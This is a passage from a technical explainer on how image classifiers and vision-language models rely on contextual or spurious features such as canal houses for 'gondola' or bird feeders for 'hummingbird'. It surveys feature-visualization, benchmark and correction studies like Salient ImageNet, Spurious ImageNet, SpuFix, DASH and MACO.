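They then showed paid online workers the 60 image regions that most activated each unit. The workers named the common theme, marked the images that didn't fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and whole scenes. In each layer, about 60 per cent of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75 per cent of their images. Among these units, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes were more common in the later layers. The scene network had more units for whole objects than the ImageNet network, which had more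 for parts of objects.

In the last convolutional stage of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen of them responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and others responded to bridges, lighthouses and windmills. The ImageNet network had 15 units for dogs.

Zhou and colleagues also asked why these objects had emerged and not others. They used 8,220 photographs in which people had labelled all the objects, and counted how often each object appeared and for how many scenes it was the most informative one. A frequent object is not always useful, since a wall appears in nearly every room and so does little to identify which room it is. The number of units per object correlated at 0.54 with the object's frequency and at 0.84 with its usefulness. These are correlations within one network, but they fit the account of training given for the dumbbell, where co-occurrence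 matters in the end only if it helps to predict the label.

Another experiment removed objects from photographs one at a time until the network got the scene wrong. Each step removed the object whose loss lowered the correct scene's score least. When the network failed, the bed remained in 87 per cent of the bedroom photographs, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. Walls take up much of most bedroom photographs, so size alone probably doesn't explain why the bed remained so often.

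### Telling Tokyo from Pittsburgh

The word "bedroom" at least suggests a bed, whereas the name of a city gives little idea of what a classifier should look for. Shi, Khademi and van Gemert, in *Deep Visual City Recognition Visualization* (2019), trained four networks to distinguish street photographs of Tokyo from street photographs of Pittsburgh. They used about 76,000 photographs of each city, and the networks were between 98.18 and 99.98 per cent accurate. The researchers didn't synthesize images. They used Grad-CAM to mark the regions of each photograph that counted towards its city, and another network to identify the objects there. For each kind of object and each city, they then calculated

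R = (the object's pixels inside the marked regions) / (all of the object's pixels).

Skyscrapers and ground stood out only for Pittsburgh, and signboards and fences only for Tokyo. Shi and colleagues point out that the label doesn't specify which objects distinguish a city, so there is no list of such objects to check the signboards against.

Tokyo also has many skyscrapers, but the networks only had to learn what distinguished these two sets of photographs. If New York had been a third class, a skyscraper might have been weak evidence for Pittsburgh.

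The two sets also differed in how the photographs were taken. The Tokyo set had 12 per location, each in a different direction, while the Pittsburgh set had 24, in 12 directions and at two angles. The networks may have partly recognized the camera set-up rather than the city. One of the smaller networks often relied on the sky or on scattered regions, which adds to this suspicion, but Shi and colleagues didn't test their networks on photographs from other sources. In a class visualization for "Pittsburgh", a skyline would be reasonable evidence for the city, but a colour cast from a particular camera would not.

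Networks can also use different parts of a photograph to predict the same label. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grad-CAM maps differed by 0.31 to 0.45 on average between two different network designs, and by 0.23 to 0.27 between two training runs of the same design.

### Gondolas and the houses behind them

Most ImageNet labels name objects, but some of those objects appear mainly in a few places. Most people who photograph a gondola are in Venice, so their pictures tend to include canals and old houses. *Spurious Features Everywhere* lists "house/river" as a spurious feature of the class "gondola", and a form of activation maximization helped to find it.

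The method splits the class score into parts. In the ResNet50 that the researchers used, the score is a weighted sum of 2,048 activations, plus a constant. For every training photograph of a class, they recorded the 2,048 products of weight and activation, and then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these products varied most from one photograph to the next. The class score of an image x then becomes

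f(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …,

where each α is the contribution of one direction. A direction often corresponds to a particular kind of photograph within the class. The search starts from a plain grey image and maximizes a single α, with a limit on the total change to the pixels. The classifier had learned to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input, and for such a network the search gives readable pictures without a blur or a generator.

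A person then looked at the picture and at the five training photographs with the highest α. A component counted as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the class, the photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly highlighted areas outside the class object. Houses and a river met these conditions for "gondola".

Since the search used neither a starting photograph nor a generator, the houses must have come through the classifier's gradient. The objective also contributed, because maximizing one component leaves out most of the score for the boat. A search on the full "gondola" score would probably restore the boat, perhaps with houses behind it. The houses also affect this classifier's predictions, since it labeled eight of ten photographs of buildings and canals "gondola" although none contained a gondola.

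The way training works suggests that scenery from one place may be harder to get rid of than an arm. Many other ImageNet classes include photographs of arms, and training on these can reduce how much an arm counts towards "dumbbell". Houses along a canal are much rarer outside the gondola class. If only 20 of the other 1.2 million training photographs showed them, the classifier could learn only from those 20 that the houses alone are not enough for "gondola". ImageNet also has no class for canals or Venice that the houses could count towards instead.

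By the same reasoning, a picture for "streetcar" might contain a city street, or the hills of San Francisco if many of the photographs came from there. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) provides some evidence about the street. It maps GoogLeNet's hidden layers using activations from a million ImageNet photographs. The researchers grouped similar activations, synthesized an image for the average of each group, and estimated how much that average contributed to each class score. In a middle layer, windows, cranes and water all contributed to the "fireboat" score. The windows contributed even more to the "streetcar" score, and the researchers concluded that buildings and watery backgrounds are an easy way to tell the two classes apart. They hand-picked these examples, and their estimates treat the later layers as linear. The images also represent average activations,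 so they don't show that buildings would appear in an image synthesized to maximize the "streetcar" score.

The suspension bridge class is different because a landmark can itself be a member of the class. If many of the training photographs showed the Golden Gate Bridge, a class visualization might have orange towers. Towers are part of a suspension bridge, but the orange would be specific to that one, and San Francisco's skyline, if it appeared, would be a contextual object.

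There seems to be no documented class visualization in which a particular landmark appears beside a gondola, streetcar or suspension bridge, so their appearance is still only an expectation. A few pictures would be easy to check, because the programmer auduno's *Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe* links to an album of GoogLeNet images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including these three. A proper count would need many searches per class, like the thousand that Cao and Johnson ran for each of their categories.

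### Towers on the horizon

In *Inceptionism*, the 2015 post that reported the dumbbells with arms, Mordvintsev and colleagues also altered ordinary photographs by picking a layer of the network and strengthening whatever it already detected in them. In the resulting well-known pictures, towers and pagodas filled the horizon lines, rocks and trees turned into buildings, and birds and insects appeared among leaves. The researchers hadn't chosen a class, so these pictures aren't evidence that the network associates a class with pagodas.

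The post doesn't give a formula, but a common way to write this objective is

½ Σ hᵢ(x)²,

where hᵢ is the activation of unit i in the chosen layer. Its gradient is Σ hᵢ∇hᵢ, so each unit pulls on the image in proportion to its current activation. Suppose a horizon with a small bump on it activates a tower unit at 2 and a fish unit at 0.1. If the two units' own gradients are equally long, the tower unit has 20 times as much influence on the first step. That step makes the bump more like a tower, which raises the unit's activation and gives it still more influence on the next one.

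The towers therefore depend on the photograph as well as on what the network has learned. With another photograph, the same layer could produce birds. A class visualization has a fixed target, so the starting image affects the result less, though scenery can still appear in it, such as the table under the milk can.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also made pictures from random noise by repeatedly applying the procedure to its own output and zooming in. They used a version of GoogLeNet trained on photographs of places. Since the pictures began as noise, any buildings in them couldn't have come from a starting photograph. Buildings would be unsurprising, because Zhou and colleagues found many units that detect buildings in their own scene network. But these pictures wouldn't show what GoogLeNet associates with any one class, because the researchers hadn't chosen a class.

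### Units that respond to a region of the world

The labels in these examples come from a fixed list, but CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, learned from free text. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found that some of its hidden units respond to a region of the world. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, such a unit responds to the names of countries and cities, local architecture, clothing and animals, prominent people from the region, and faces of ethnicities common there. It also responds to the region's location on an unlabeled world map.

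An optimized image for a unit like this could combine a temple, an animal and some lettering. If the unit represents a geographic region, the temple and the animal both belong in the image, but someone looking for a single object would think them unrelated and the unit polysemantic.

Faces in such a picture can still be a problem, because you can't tell from a face where a photograph was taken, even if similar faces often appear in photographs from that region. The unit may summarize the captions well, but it is a bad basis for guessing a person's nationality, because the correlation holds for many people in the region and not for others.

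### What the labels leave open

A training label is only a number that assigns a photograph to one of a thousand classes. Suppose every photograph in the gondola class shows both a boat and canal houses, and no other photograph shows either. The classifier could follow any of four rules: boat, houses, both together, or at least one of them. All four fit the training data. A photograph of canal houses without a boat, labelled as another class, would rule out "houses" and "at least one". A photograph of a gondola in a boatyard, correctly labelled, would rule out "houses" and "both together". It takes both photographs to rule out everything except "boat", the rule that people had in mind.

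A network can also use the same feature as evidence for several classes, even when the feature belongs to only some of them. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that, in its map of GoogLeNet's activations, patterns for the sea count towards "seashore" and also towards "starfish" and "sea lion", although no animals are visible in them. The sea is part of what "seashore" means but only context for "starfish", so a synthesized image of waves would be a misleading picture of the animal.

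People can also disagree about what a class means. *Spurious Features Everywhere* lists the shop front as a spurious feature of "bookshop", while Nguyen and colleagues treated it as one of the facets of "grocery store". The front is proper evidence if a bookshop is a kind of building, but the shelves matter more if it is a room full of books. Zhou and colleagues found that their scene network depended on the shelves, because a bookcase remained in 96 per cent of bookstore images after objects were removed. Testing the classifier on the fronts of shops that don't sell books avoids the disagreement, because the label "bookshop" is wrong for those under either meaning.

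## Testing whether an accompanying object affects the classification

Researchers can test whether an extra object in a synthesized image affects the classification by pasting that object into a photograph, removing it from one, or using photographs that show it without the class object. Nguyen and colleagues used the last method when they erased the bird from its branch. Other studies have run such tests on many ImageNet classes and counted how often the label changes.

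### A map of a million activations

Carter and colleagues introduced the activation atlas in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, and it led to a test in which an object is pasted into an image. They built each atlas for a single hidden layer of GoogLeNet, in five steps.

1. Run a million training photographs through the network. For each one, record the layer's activations at a single random position away from the edges.
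2. Place these million lists of numbers on a plane with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Lay a grid over the plane and average the activations in each cell.
4. Synthesize an image for each average by activation maximization.
5. Label each cell with the class whose score it raises most.

The target in step 4 is a combination of units. If v is the cell's average and h the activations that the synthesized image produces, the search maximizes

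(h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is h·v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between h and v. A search that maximized h·v alone could succeed by activating a few units very strongly. The cosine rewards images that activate all the units in the same proportions as the average.

For step 5, Carter and colleagues estimated the contribution of the activations to the score s_c of class c as

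Σ hᵢ ∂s_c/∂hᵢ

and averaged this over the cell. They then used the contributions to compare related classes. For "snorkel" and "scuba diver", they arranged the synthesized images by how much more each one supported one class than the other. Clear tubes and bird-like creatures appeared on the snorkel side. On the scuba side were shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic, which also contributed strongly to the "steam locomotive" score.

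### Pasting in the unexpected object

To test this, Carter and colleagues pasted a picture resembling the metallic object into a photograph labelled "snorkel". They concluded that the network seems to use its detectors for steam locomotives to recognize air tanks, which help it identify a scuba diver. Comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark" revealed a detector that responded to both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". According to the article, these results closely followed the pattern of the earlier examples.

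A simple example can reproduce that sequence. Suppose the photograph scores 12 for "grey whale", 10 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball". Pasting in a baseball of size t lowers the whale score by t, because it covers part of the picture. It also raises the shark score by t and the baseball score by 4t. The shark score is then the highest when t is between 1 and 3.3, and the baseball score is the highest above that. This happens only because the shark score started close to the whale score. The same baseball would be much less likely to change the label of a teapot photograph to "great white shark", so the rate at which labels change depends on the pair of classes as well as on the pasted object.

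Both objects probably affect the classification because of visual resemblance, as with the polysemantic unit that responded to cats and cars. They aren't contextual like the arm on the dumbbell, since locomotives don't appear next to scuba divers in photographs. A pasting test can therefore confirm that an object affects the classification even if the training photographs never show it with the class.

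Noodles appeared on the "wok" side of a comparison with "frying pan", and Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. Pasting in noodles lowered the score for the original class, "frying pan", less than pasting in objects did in the other examples. Counting the training photographs with noodles in each class would test this suspicion.

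Carter and colleagues also tried ten pasted pictures for each comparison on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The label changed to the intended class in about two out of five photographs. The rate rose to about half when they chose the best corner and size for each photograph, though choosing the best of several attempts would raise the rate for almost any picture. They compared each picture with a patch of random noise to check that the picture did more than cover the original object.

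These rates don't apply to class comparisons in general, because the researchers chose the pictures by hand, tested one network and say that some comparisons reveal no such pictures. The test shows how the network responds to the object, but a picture of a locomotive under water is unnatural, so the test doesn't show how often this response causes mistakes in ordinary photographs.

### Sorting features into object and surroundings

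A systematic search requires deciding which features belong to the object. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) had people decide. They used a robust ResNet50, as the gondola study did, which had been trained to withstand small changes to its input. For each class, they took the 2,048 units in the layer just before the class scores, multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight for that class, and kept the five units with the largest products.

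Crowd workers saw the five photographs that most activated each unit, heat maps of the responsible regions, and photographs whose pixels the researchers had changed to increase the activation. This alteration is activation maximization starting from a photograph, and it can resolve cases where a heat map is ambiguous. For example, one heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, but the alteration strengthened the wires.

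Five workers judged whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or background, and the majority decided. They judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. Singla and Feizi had picked the 232 classes because several networks were most or least accurate on them, so the classes were not a random sample. But Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* and found a similar proportion of spurious features, 630 of 5,000, in 357 classes.

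### Adding noise to the surroundings

These judgements show that the robust network responds to features outside the object. To find out whether ordinary networks depend on them, Singla and Feizi added noise to the relevant parts of photographs. If x is the photograph, z is random noise and m is a heat map with values between 0 and 1, the altered photograph is

x + σ(z ⊙ m),

where ⊙ multiplies the two position by position and σ sets the strength of the noise. They preferred noise to black patches because networks rarely see black patches in training, and accuracy might fall for that reason alone.

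An ordinary ResNet50 correctly labelled 95.4 per cent of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any one of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, although the content was still recognizable. Adding noise to a feature of the duck, such as its head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. The smaller drop is harder to interpret, because a network that can't use the head may still recognize the duck by its body.

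Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which adding noise to some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than adding noise to some feature of the object. This criterion is weak because one unimportant feature of the object is enough to meet it. A better test compares the effect of adding noise to all the known object features at once with the effect of adding it to all the known spurious ones. On that test, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the surroundings as from noise on the object.

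Accuracy fell much more for some classes than for others. Without noise, one network was 100 per cent accurate on both "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". With very strong noise on the spurious regions, it still recognized about 40 per cent of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

### Removing the context or showing it alone

Like Nemes and Jordan's grey paint, noise tests whether a network needs the context, not whether the context is enough on its own. The answers can differ. Let o be 1 if a photograph shows the object and 0 if it doesn't, and let c do the same for the context. Two networks might compute the class score like this:

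| Photograph | max(3o, 2c) | 2o + 2oc |
|---|---|---|
| Object with context | 3 | 4 |
| Object alone | 3 | 2 |
| Context alone | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, removing the context from a photograph of the object doesn't change the score, but the context alone produces a score of 2. In the second, removing the context halves the score, and the context alone produces a score of 0. A bed with no cat in the image could therefore still raise a detector's confidence that there is a cat, even though painting the beds grey didn't make the cats harder to find.

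### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for context that leads the classifier to predict a class even when the class object is absent. They call such spurious features harmful. They split each class score into components, as described for the gondola, and synthesized an image for each of the 128 components that varied most. They kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. One researcher inspected these ten for every ImageNet class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 components as spurious, and a second person agreed on 322 of them, spread across 233 classes.

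This is fewer than the 630 features that Singla and colleagues found, partly because the criteria were stricter. Neuhaus and colleagues started each search from a plain grey image, so the network had to produce the feature instead of strengthening one already in a photograph. For 46 of the 100 classes that they chose for further tests, including "hummingbird" and "dumbbell", Singla and colleagues' method had found no spurious feature.

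One image synthesized for the class "hummingbird" showed a bird feeder and no bird. Of the training photographs of hummingbirds, 15 per cent showed a feeder and another 15 per cent showed part of one. Although most of the photographs showed no feeder, hummingbird feeders appeared in no other class.

To test the feature alone, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, and added some from Flickr. They show ten pictures of feeders or red flowers without a hummingbird that four classifiers labelled "hummingbird". Two of the pictures had bees on the feeder, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

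The ten pictures are not a fair sample, because the researchers had kept only photographs on which the classifiers agreed. They therefore collected ten photographs for each of three classes without consulting any classifier. The robust network labelled six of the ten feeders "hummingbird", seven of the ten American flags "flagpole", and eight of the ten scenes without a boat "gondola". With ten photographs per class, these rates are rough, but they are better estimates of how often the feature alone is enough to produce the label.

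### Comparing classifiers on the same photographs

The larger test set, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. Each photograph shows the spurious feature, and two people agreed that the class object was absent. Neuhaus and colleagues compared the class probabilities for these photographs with those for ordinary test photographs of the class. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher class probability than a random photograph of the feature alone. An AUC of 1 means the classifier always ranks the object higher, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

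The table gives the average over the 100 classes. Its last two columns show the result of SpuFix, a correction applied after training.

| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | AUC | Accuracy with SpuFix (%) | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 57.4 | 0.630 | 56.8 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network | 84.8 | 0.803 | 84.8 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 81.1 | 0.850 | 81.1 | 0.859 |
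| ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 87.0 | 0.910 | 87.0 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 86.0 | 0.917 | 85.9 | 0.925 |
| EVA-G, a very large transformer | 89.8 | 0.919 | 89.8 | 0.925 |

The robust ResNet50 did much worse than the others, including an ordinary ResNet50, which reached 0.851. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the robust network because Neuhaus and colleagues had used its components to rank the photographs. But the robust network from the earlier study, which was not used to rank them, reached only 0.651. Singla and colleagues also found, in tests with noise, that robust training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. A feature that appears clearly in a robust network's synthesized image may therefore matter less to an ordinary network.

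The studies agree less about the effect of architecture. Singla and colleagues compared 42 networks and found transformers more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. Neuhaus and colleagues found no clear trend. Their different tests could explain this, since the first study adds noise around an object and the second shows the context without the object.

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with far more classes, clearly helped. Its classes include bird feeders, eucalyptus and flags, which are spurious features for "hummingbird", "koala" and "flagpole" in the smaller version. This fits the earlier argument that an "arm" class would reduce the weight of arms in the "dumbbell" score. But the larger dataset also has many more photographs, so the extra labels may explain only part of the improvement.

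A classifier with a high AUC can also make frequent mistakes. The pretrained ConvNeXt-L had an AUC of 0.93 for "quill", but it gave that label to more than 70 per cent of the photographs of handwriting without a quill. The AUC was still high because it measures only ranking, and the network usually gave photographs with a quill an even higher probability. For "puck", the AUC was 0.69, and the network gave the label to every photograph without a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues explain that the puck is tiny or invisible in photographs of ice hockey, so the network learned to recognize the players and the rink.

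### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to find the training photographs that contain the spurious feature and remove them or give them less weight. Neuhaus and colleagues considered the relabelling this would need too much work. SpuFix instead changes the class score after training. If f(x) is the original score and αₗ(x) the contribution of spurious component l, the new score is

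f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0),

summed over the components that people marked as spurious. The feature can then no longer raise the score, though it can still lower it. For a classifier with different components, the researchers look for the direction in its last layer that varies most closely with αₗ across the training photographs of the class.

On the thirty photographs collected without a classifier, SpuFix reduced the robust network's mistakes from six to three for "hummingbird", from eight to four for "gondola" and from seven to none for "flagpole". Its AUC for "bookshop" rose from 0.332 to 0.932. An AUC below 0.5 means that, before SpuFix, the network usually gave shop fronts of other businesses a higher "bookshop" probability than photographs of bookshops.

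The robust network lost 0.6 points of accuracy. Most other classifiers lost at most 0.1 but also gained much less. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the lost accuracy was undeserved. In many test photographs for "balance beam" and "puck", cropping has removed the object, so a classifier can get the label right only from the surroundings.

Singla and colleagues trained the network with noise added to everything outside the object and penalized it for being sensitive to those regions. This raised accuracy on photographs with noisy surroundings by 12 points and ordinary accuracy by 0.58 points. However, the noisy test photographs had the same kind of noise used in training, so part of the 12-point gain may come from tolerance to noise. Testing the network on unaltered photographs of the context alone would show whether it had stopped relying on the context.

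Completely removing the influence of context isn't always desirable. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick whose flame is so bright that the stick is hard to see. The flame is good evidence that a stick is there, even though it isn't part of the stick.

### Vision-language models

Recent tests look mainly at vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched for photographs that lead such a model to answer "yes" to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" when there is no leopard. One version of their method begins with a form of activation maximization. It adjusts the input of an image generator to minimize

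−log p("yes") − log(1 − p_det),

where p("yes") is the probability that the model answers "yes" and p_det is the confidence of a separate object detector that the object is present. Without the second term, the search could simply draw a leopard.

The method then uses the synthesized images as queries. For each object, it retrieves 1,000 similar photographs from a collection of billions, and discards those in which the detector finds the object and those for which the model answers "no". To check that the mistake is systematic, it looks for more photographs similar to the remaining ones, and groups the results. For three models and 380 objects, Augustin and colleagues found more than 19,000 groups with 950,000 photographs in total. They checked 3,800 of the photographs by eye and found that 5.2 per cent did contain the object and 7.8 per cent were ambiguous.

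Augustin and colleagues also tried queries that a language model wrote based on what might plausibly accompany each object. For PaliGemma, one of the three models, the synthesized images led to 3,895 groups and the written queries to 1,892. The written queries tended to find obvious context, such as waterfalls for "dam". The synthesized images also led to objects that few people would have thought to test, including cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench for "dam", and beads for "leopard". The researchers suggest that the existence of leopard-print beads may explain the last case, although the beads in the photographs had no such pattern.

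A larger language model didn't help much with these photographs. They misled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL 19 per cent of the time on average, and the 72-billion-parameter version 18 per cent of the time. Changing the part of the model that processes images made more difference. Three models that differed mainly in that part gave false answers to between 43 and 60 per cent of the photographs.

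Augustin and colleagues then retrained PaliGemma to answer "no" to these photographs. Its accuracy rose from 56.4 to 68.0 per cent on their own benchmark, which used different photographs, but fell from 87.2 to 86.4 per cent on an older benchmark for absent objects. The model also became slightly worse at captioning and at answering other questions.

### Whether the problem has shrunk

In the comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues, ImageNet classifiers that were more accurate or trained on more data generally depended less on spurious features. But a few classes, such as "flagpole" and "bakery", remained difficult even for strong networks, with an AUC as low as 0.5.

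Trends are harder to identify for vision-language models because the benchmarks differ so much. Augustin and colleagues tested four models that they had not used to build their new benchmark. On the older benchmark, three of them correctly answered "no" about 96 per cent of the time. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, gave valid answers for only 77.5 per cent of the images, and 92.7 per cent of those answers were a correct "no". On the new benchmark, GPT-4o-mini did best, correctly answering "no" for 76.7 per cent of the photographs, while the worst model did so for 40.9 per cent. These photographs had already misled two other models, so the figures don't measure error rates in everyday use, but they do show that a model can score well on the older benchmark and still have the problem.

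The same caution applies to *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation from questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The best of 15 models answered only 37.1 per cent of the resulting questions correctly. Training on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, apparently by teaching the model to use the whole image more generally. This suggests that training can correct much of the weakness.

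All of these scores come from models released by mid-2025, so newer models may do better, but researchers still treat the problem as unsolved. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names the frequent pairing of objects and backgrounds in training data as an important cause of false answers about absent objects. It adds that benchmarks often report an overall error rate without separating answers based on the object from answers based on its background. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) tried to measure that difference by estimating how much a co-occurring object causes the false answer. Most methods for finding spurious correlations also need a set classification task, while people use vision-language models for many tasks that have no fixed list of classes. *SPELUNKA* (2026) addresses this gap.

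## Whether the extra object comes from the classifier or the image prior

A test on photographs can show whether a hand raises a classifier's "cell phone" score. Even if a hand does raise the score, the hand in a synthesized picture of a phone may have come from a learned prior (an image prior trained on photographs).

### Searching over codes instead of pixels

The hand with the cell phone came from a search that used the generator method of Nguyen and colleagues (2016). To train the generator, one first runs an ImageNet photograph x through CaffeNet and records the 4,096 activations of its sixth layer. These are the code y. The generator turns the code back into a picture G(y), and training pushes this picture towards three goals:

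- its pixels should be close to those of x
- its activations in an earlier layer of CaffeNet should be close to those of x
- a second network, which learns at the same time to distinguish real photographs from generated ones, should mistake it for a real one.

The generator's weights then stay fixed, and the search looks for the code that maximizes

s_c(G(y)) − λ‖y‖,

where s_c is the class score and λ is 0.005. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the picture, and from there through the generator to the code. The method also keeps each number in the code between zero and three times its standard deviation for real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

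The code comes from CaffeNet, which was also the main classifier under study. It leaves out many details of the photograph, and the generator fills them in with whatever made its reconstructions accurate and realistic during training. For a phone, those details may include a hand. If the generator could undo CaffeNet's processing perfectly, the search would find the code with the highest class score and the generator would turn it into an image without adding such details.

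Nguyen and colleagues also tried random combinations of λ, the step size and the number of steps, and kept the settings that gave the best pictures. If people find a phone in a hand more lifelike than a floating phone, selecting settings this way could also favour pictures with hands.

A search for the training photograph closest to each synthesized image found no sign that the generator copies photographs. But a generator can learn that hands appear with phones without storing any photograph.

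Nguyen and colleagues give another example with the same ambiguity, a hidden unit that responded to television screens in a network trained to recognize scenes. The images synthesized for this unit also showed people on the screens. They concluded that the unit responds to those people as well, but the generator could have added them, since television screens often show people.

### The prior times the class probability

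In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe activation maximization as drawing pictures from a probability distribution,

p(x, c) = p(x) p(c | x).

This is the split between prior and classifier behind the argument for the log-softmax. Each step of the search changes the picture by

ε₁ ∂log p(c | x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(x)/∂x + noise.

The first term makes the class more probable, and the second makes the picture more realistic. Noise of strength ε₃ keeps the search moving so that it produces varied pictures.

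Earlier methods correspond to particular values of (ε₁, ε₂, ε₃). An unconstrained search uses (1, 0, 0), which treats all pictures as equally likely. Adding a norm penalty gives (1, λ, 0) with a Gaussian prior. The 2016 generator method uses (1, 1, 0), but it searches over codes instead of pixels, with a simple hand-made prior over codes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* added noise and a learned prior over codes.

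The formula also shows how the two sources combine. Suppose two pictures of a phone differ only in that x₁ shows a hand and x₀ doesn't. Then

p(x₁, c) / p(x₀, c) = [p(x₁) / p(x₀)] × [p(c | x₁) / p(c | x₀)].

The odds that a picture shows a hand are the odds under the image prior multiplied by a factor from the classifier. The factor is 1 if the classifier ignores hands, and 9 if the probability of "cell phone" is 0.9 with a hand and 0.1 without one. If the method draws pictures exactly in these proportions, the share that show a hand is as follows.

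| | Prior odds of a hand 3 to 1 | Prior odds of a hand 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier ignores hands (factor 1) | 75% | 25% |
| Classifier favours hands (factor 9) | 96% | 75% |

A share of 75 per cent can come from a classifier that ignores hands or from one that relies on them heavily, the same ambiguity as in the two-feature dumbbell example. Looking only for the most probable picture makes the ambiguity worse, because that picture shows a hand in every case except the one with a 25 per cent share.

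### Pictures in swapped colours

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator overrides what a classifier has learned. They trained three networks of CaffeNet's design, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network, they reordered the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green, which turns a yellow banana cyan. For another, they cut each photograph into quarters and rearranged the quarters at random. For the third, they blurred the photographs.

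All three tests used the same generator, which had learned from ordinary photographs. Its pictures for the ordinary classes often looked natural, but those for the altered classes had swapped colours, cut-up objects or washed-out detail. The classifier can therefore make this generator produce images quite unlike ordinary photographs. In the survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest using this to find bugs, since a program that accidentally swaps the colour channels may still classify accurately.

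The colour test is a poor guide to extra objects. Its classifier had to distinguish ordinary photographs from recoloured ones, so the wrong colours were strong evidence for an altered class. In the table's terms, the classifier's factor was very large. The test shows that the classifier overrides the generator when this factor is very large, but a generator that passes the test can still add a hand when the factor is 1.

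The ordinary classes don't help either. Their natural colours could come from the classifier, the generator or both.

A corresponding test for objects would train one classifier on phone photographs with hands and another on phone photographs without them. If hands were equally common in both classifiers' other classes and the generator stayed the same, fewer hands in the second classifier's pictures would show that the classifier matters. Any remaining hands could come from the generator, although researchers would also need to test the second classifier on photographs. The cut-up images come somewhat closer to such a test, since they show that the generator can separate parts that normally belong together. But the classifier's training also strongly favoured that arrangement.

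### MACO: fixed strengths and free phases

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, avoid a generator because they consider it impossible to separate its contribution from the classifier's. Their method, MACO, also works with an image's Fourier components. Each wave has a strength r and a phase φ, which determines where its crests lie. MACO sets every strength to its average over ImageNet and changes only the phases:

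x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which adds the waves together. This stops the search from filling the picture with fine static, since the fine waves can't become stronger than they are in an average photograph. The phases still allow recognizable shapes, and experiments on human vision suggest that people recognize objects mainly by phase.

As with a blur, a recognizable arm in a MACO picture must have come through the classifier's gradient. But the constraint may affect how much background appears. The strengths fix the picture's total contrast, and a dumbbell on a blank background might have too little. The search would then have to add contrast somewhere, perhaps by repeating the dumbbell or adding scenery. MACO partly hides such areas with a transparency map, which shows only the parts where the gradient was strong during the search.

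Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*, using 500 pictures per network. They left out learned priors, which would automatically improve two of their three measures. The first was the distance from real photographs of the class, which fell from 1,817 to 1,097 for a vision transformer. The second was FID, which compares a set of pictures with a set of photographs and is lower when they are more alike. It fell only from 257.8 to 241.7.

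The third measure was how often six other classifiers recognized the class. For pictures made with a ResNet, these classifiers were 82 to 97 per cent accurate with MACO and 20 to 64 per cent accurate with the older method. The higher accuracy makes it less likely that MACO's pictures depend on a peculiarity of one network, but it doesn't rule out contextual objects. If all the classifiers associate water with ducks, they may all classify a picture of water as a duck.

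They also ran a study in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and judged which copy would activate a class output more. People who had seen MACO pictures did significantly better than people who had seen none, while the older pictures made no significant difference. The task provides little evidence about scenery, because the researchers avoided hiding the background. Hiding it had made the answers too easy in a pilot study.

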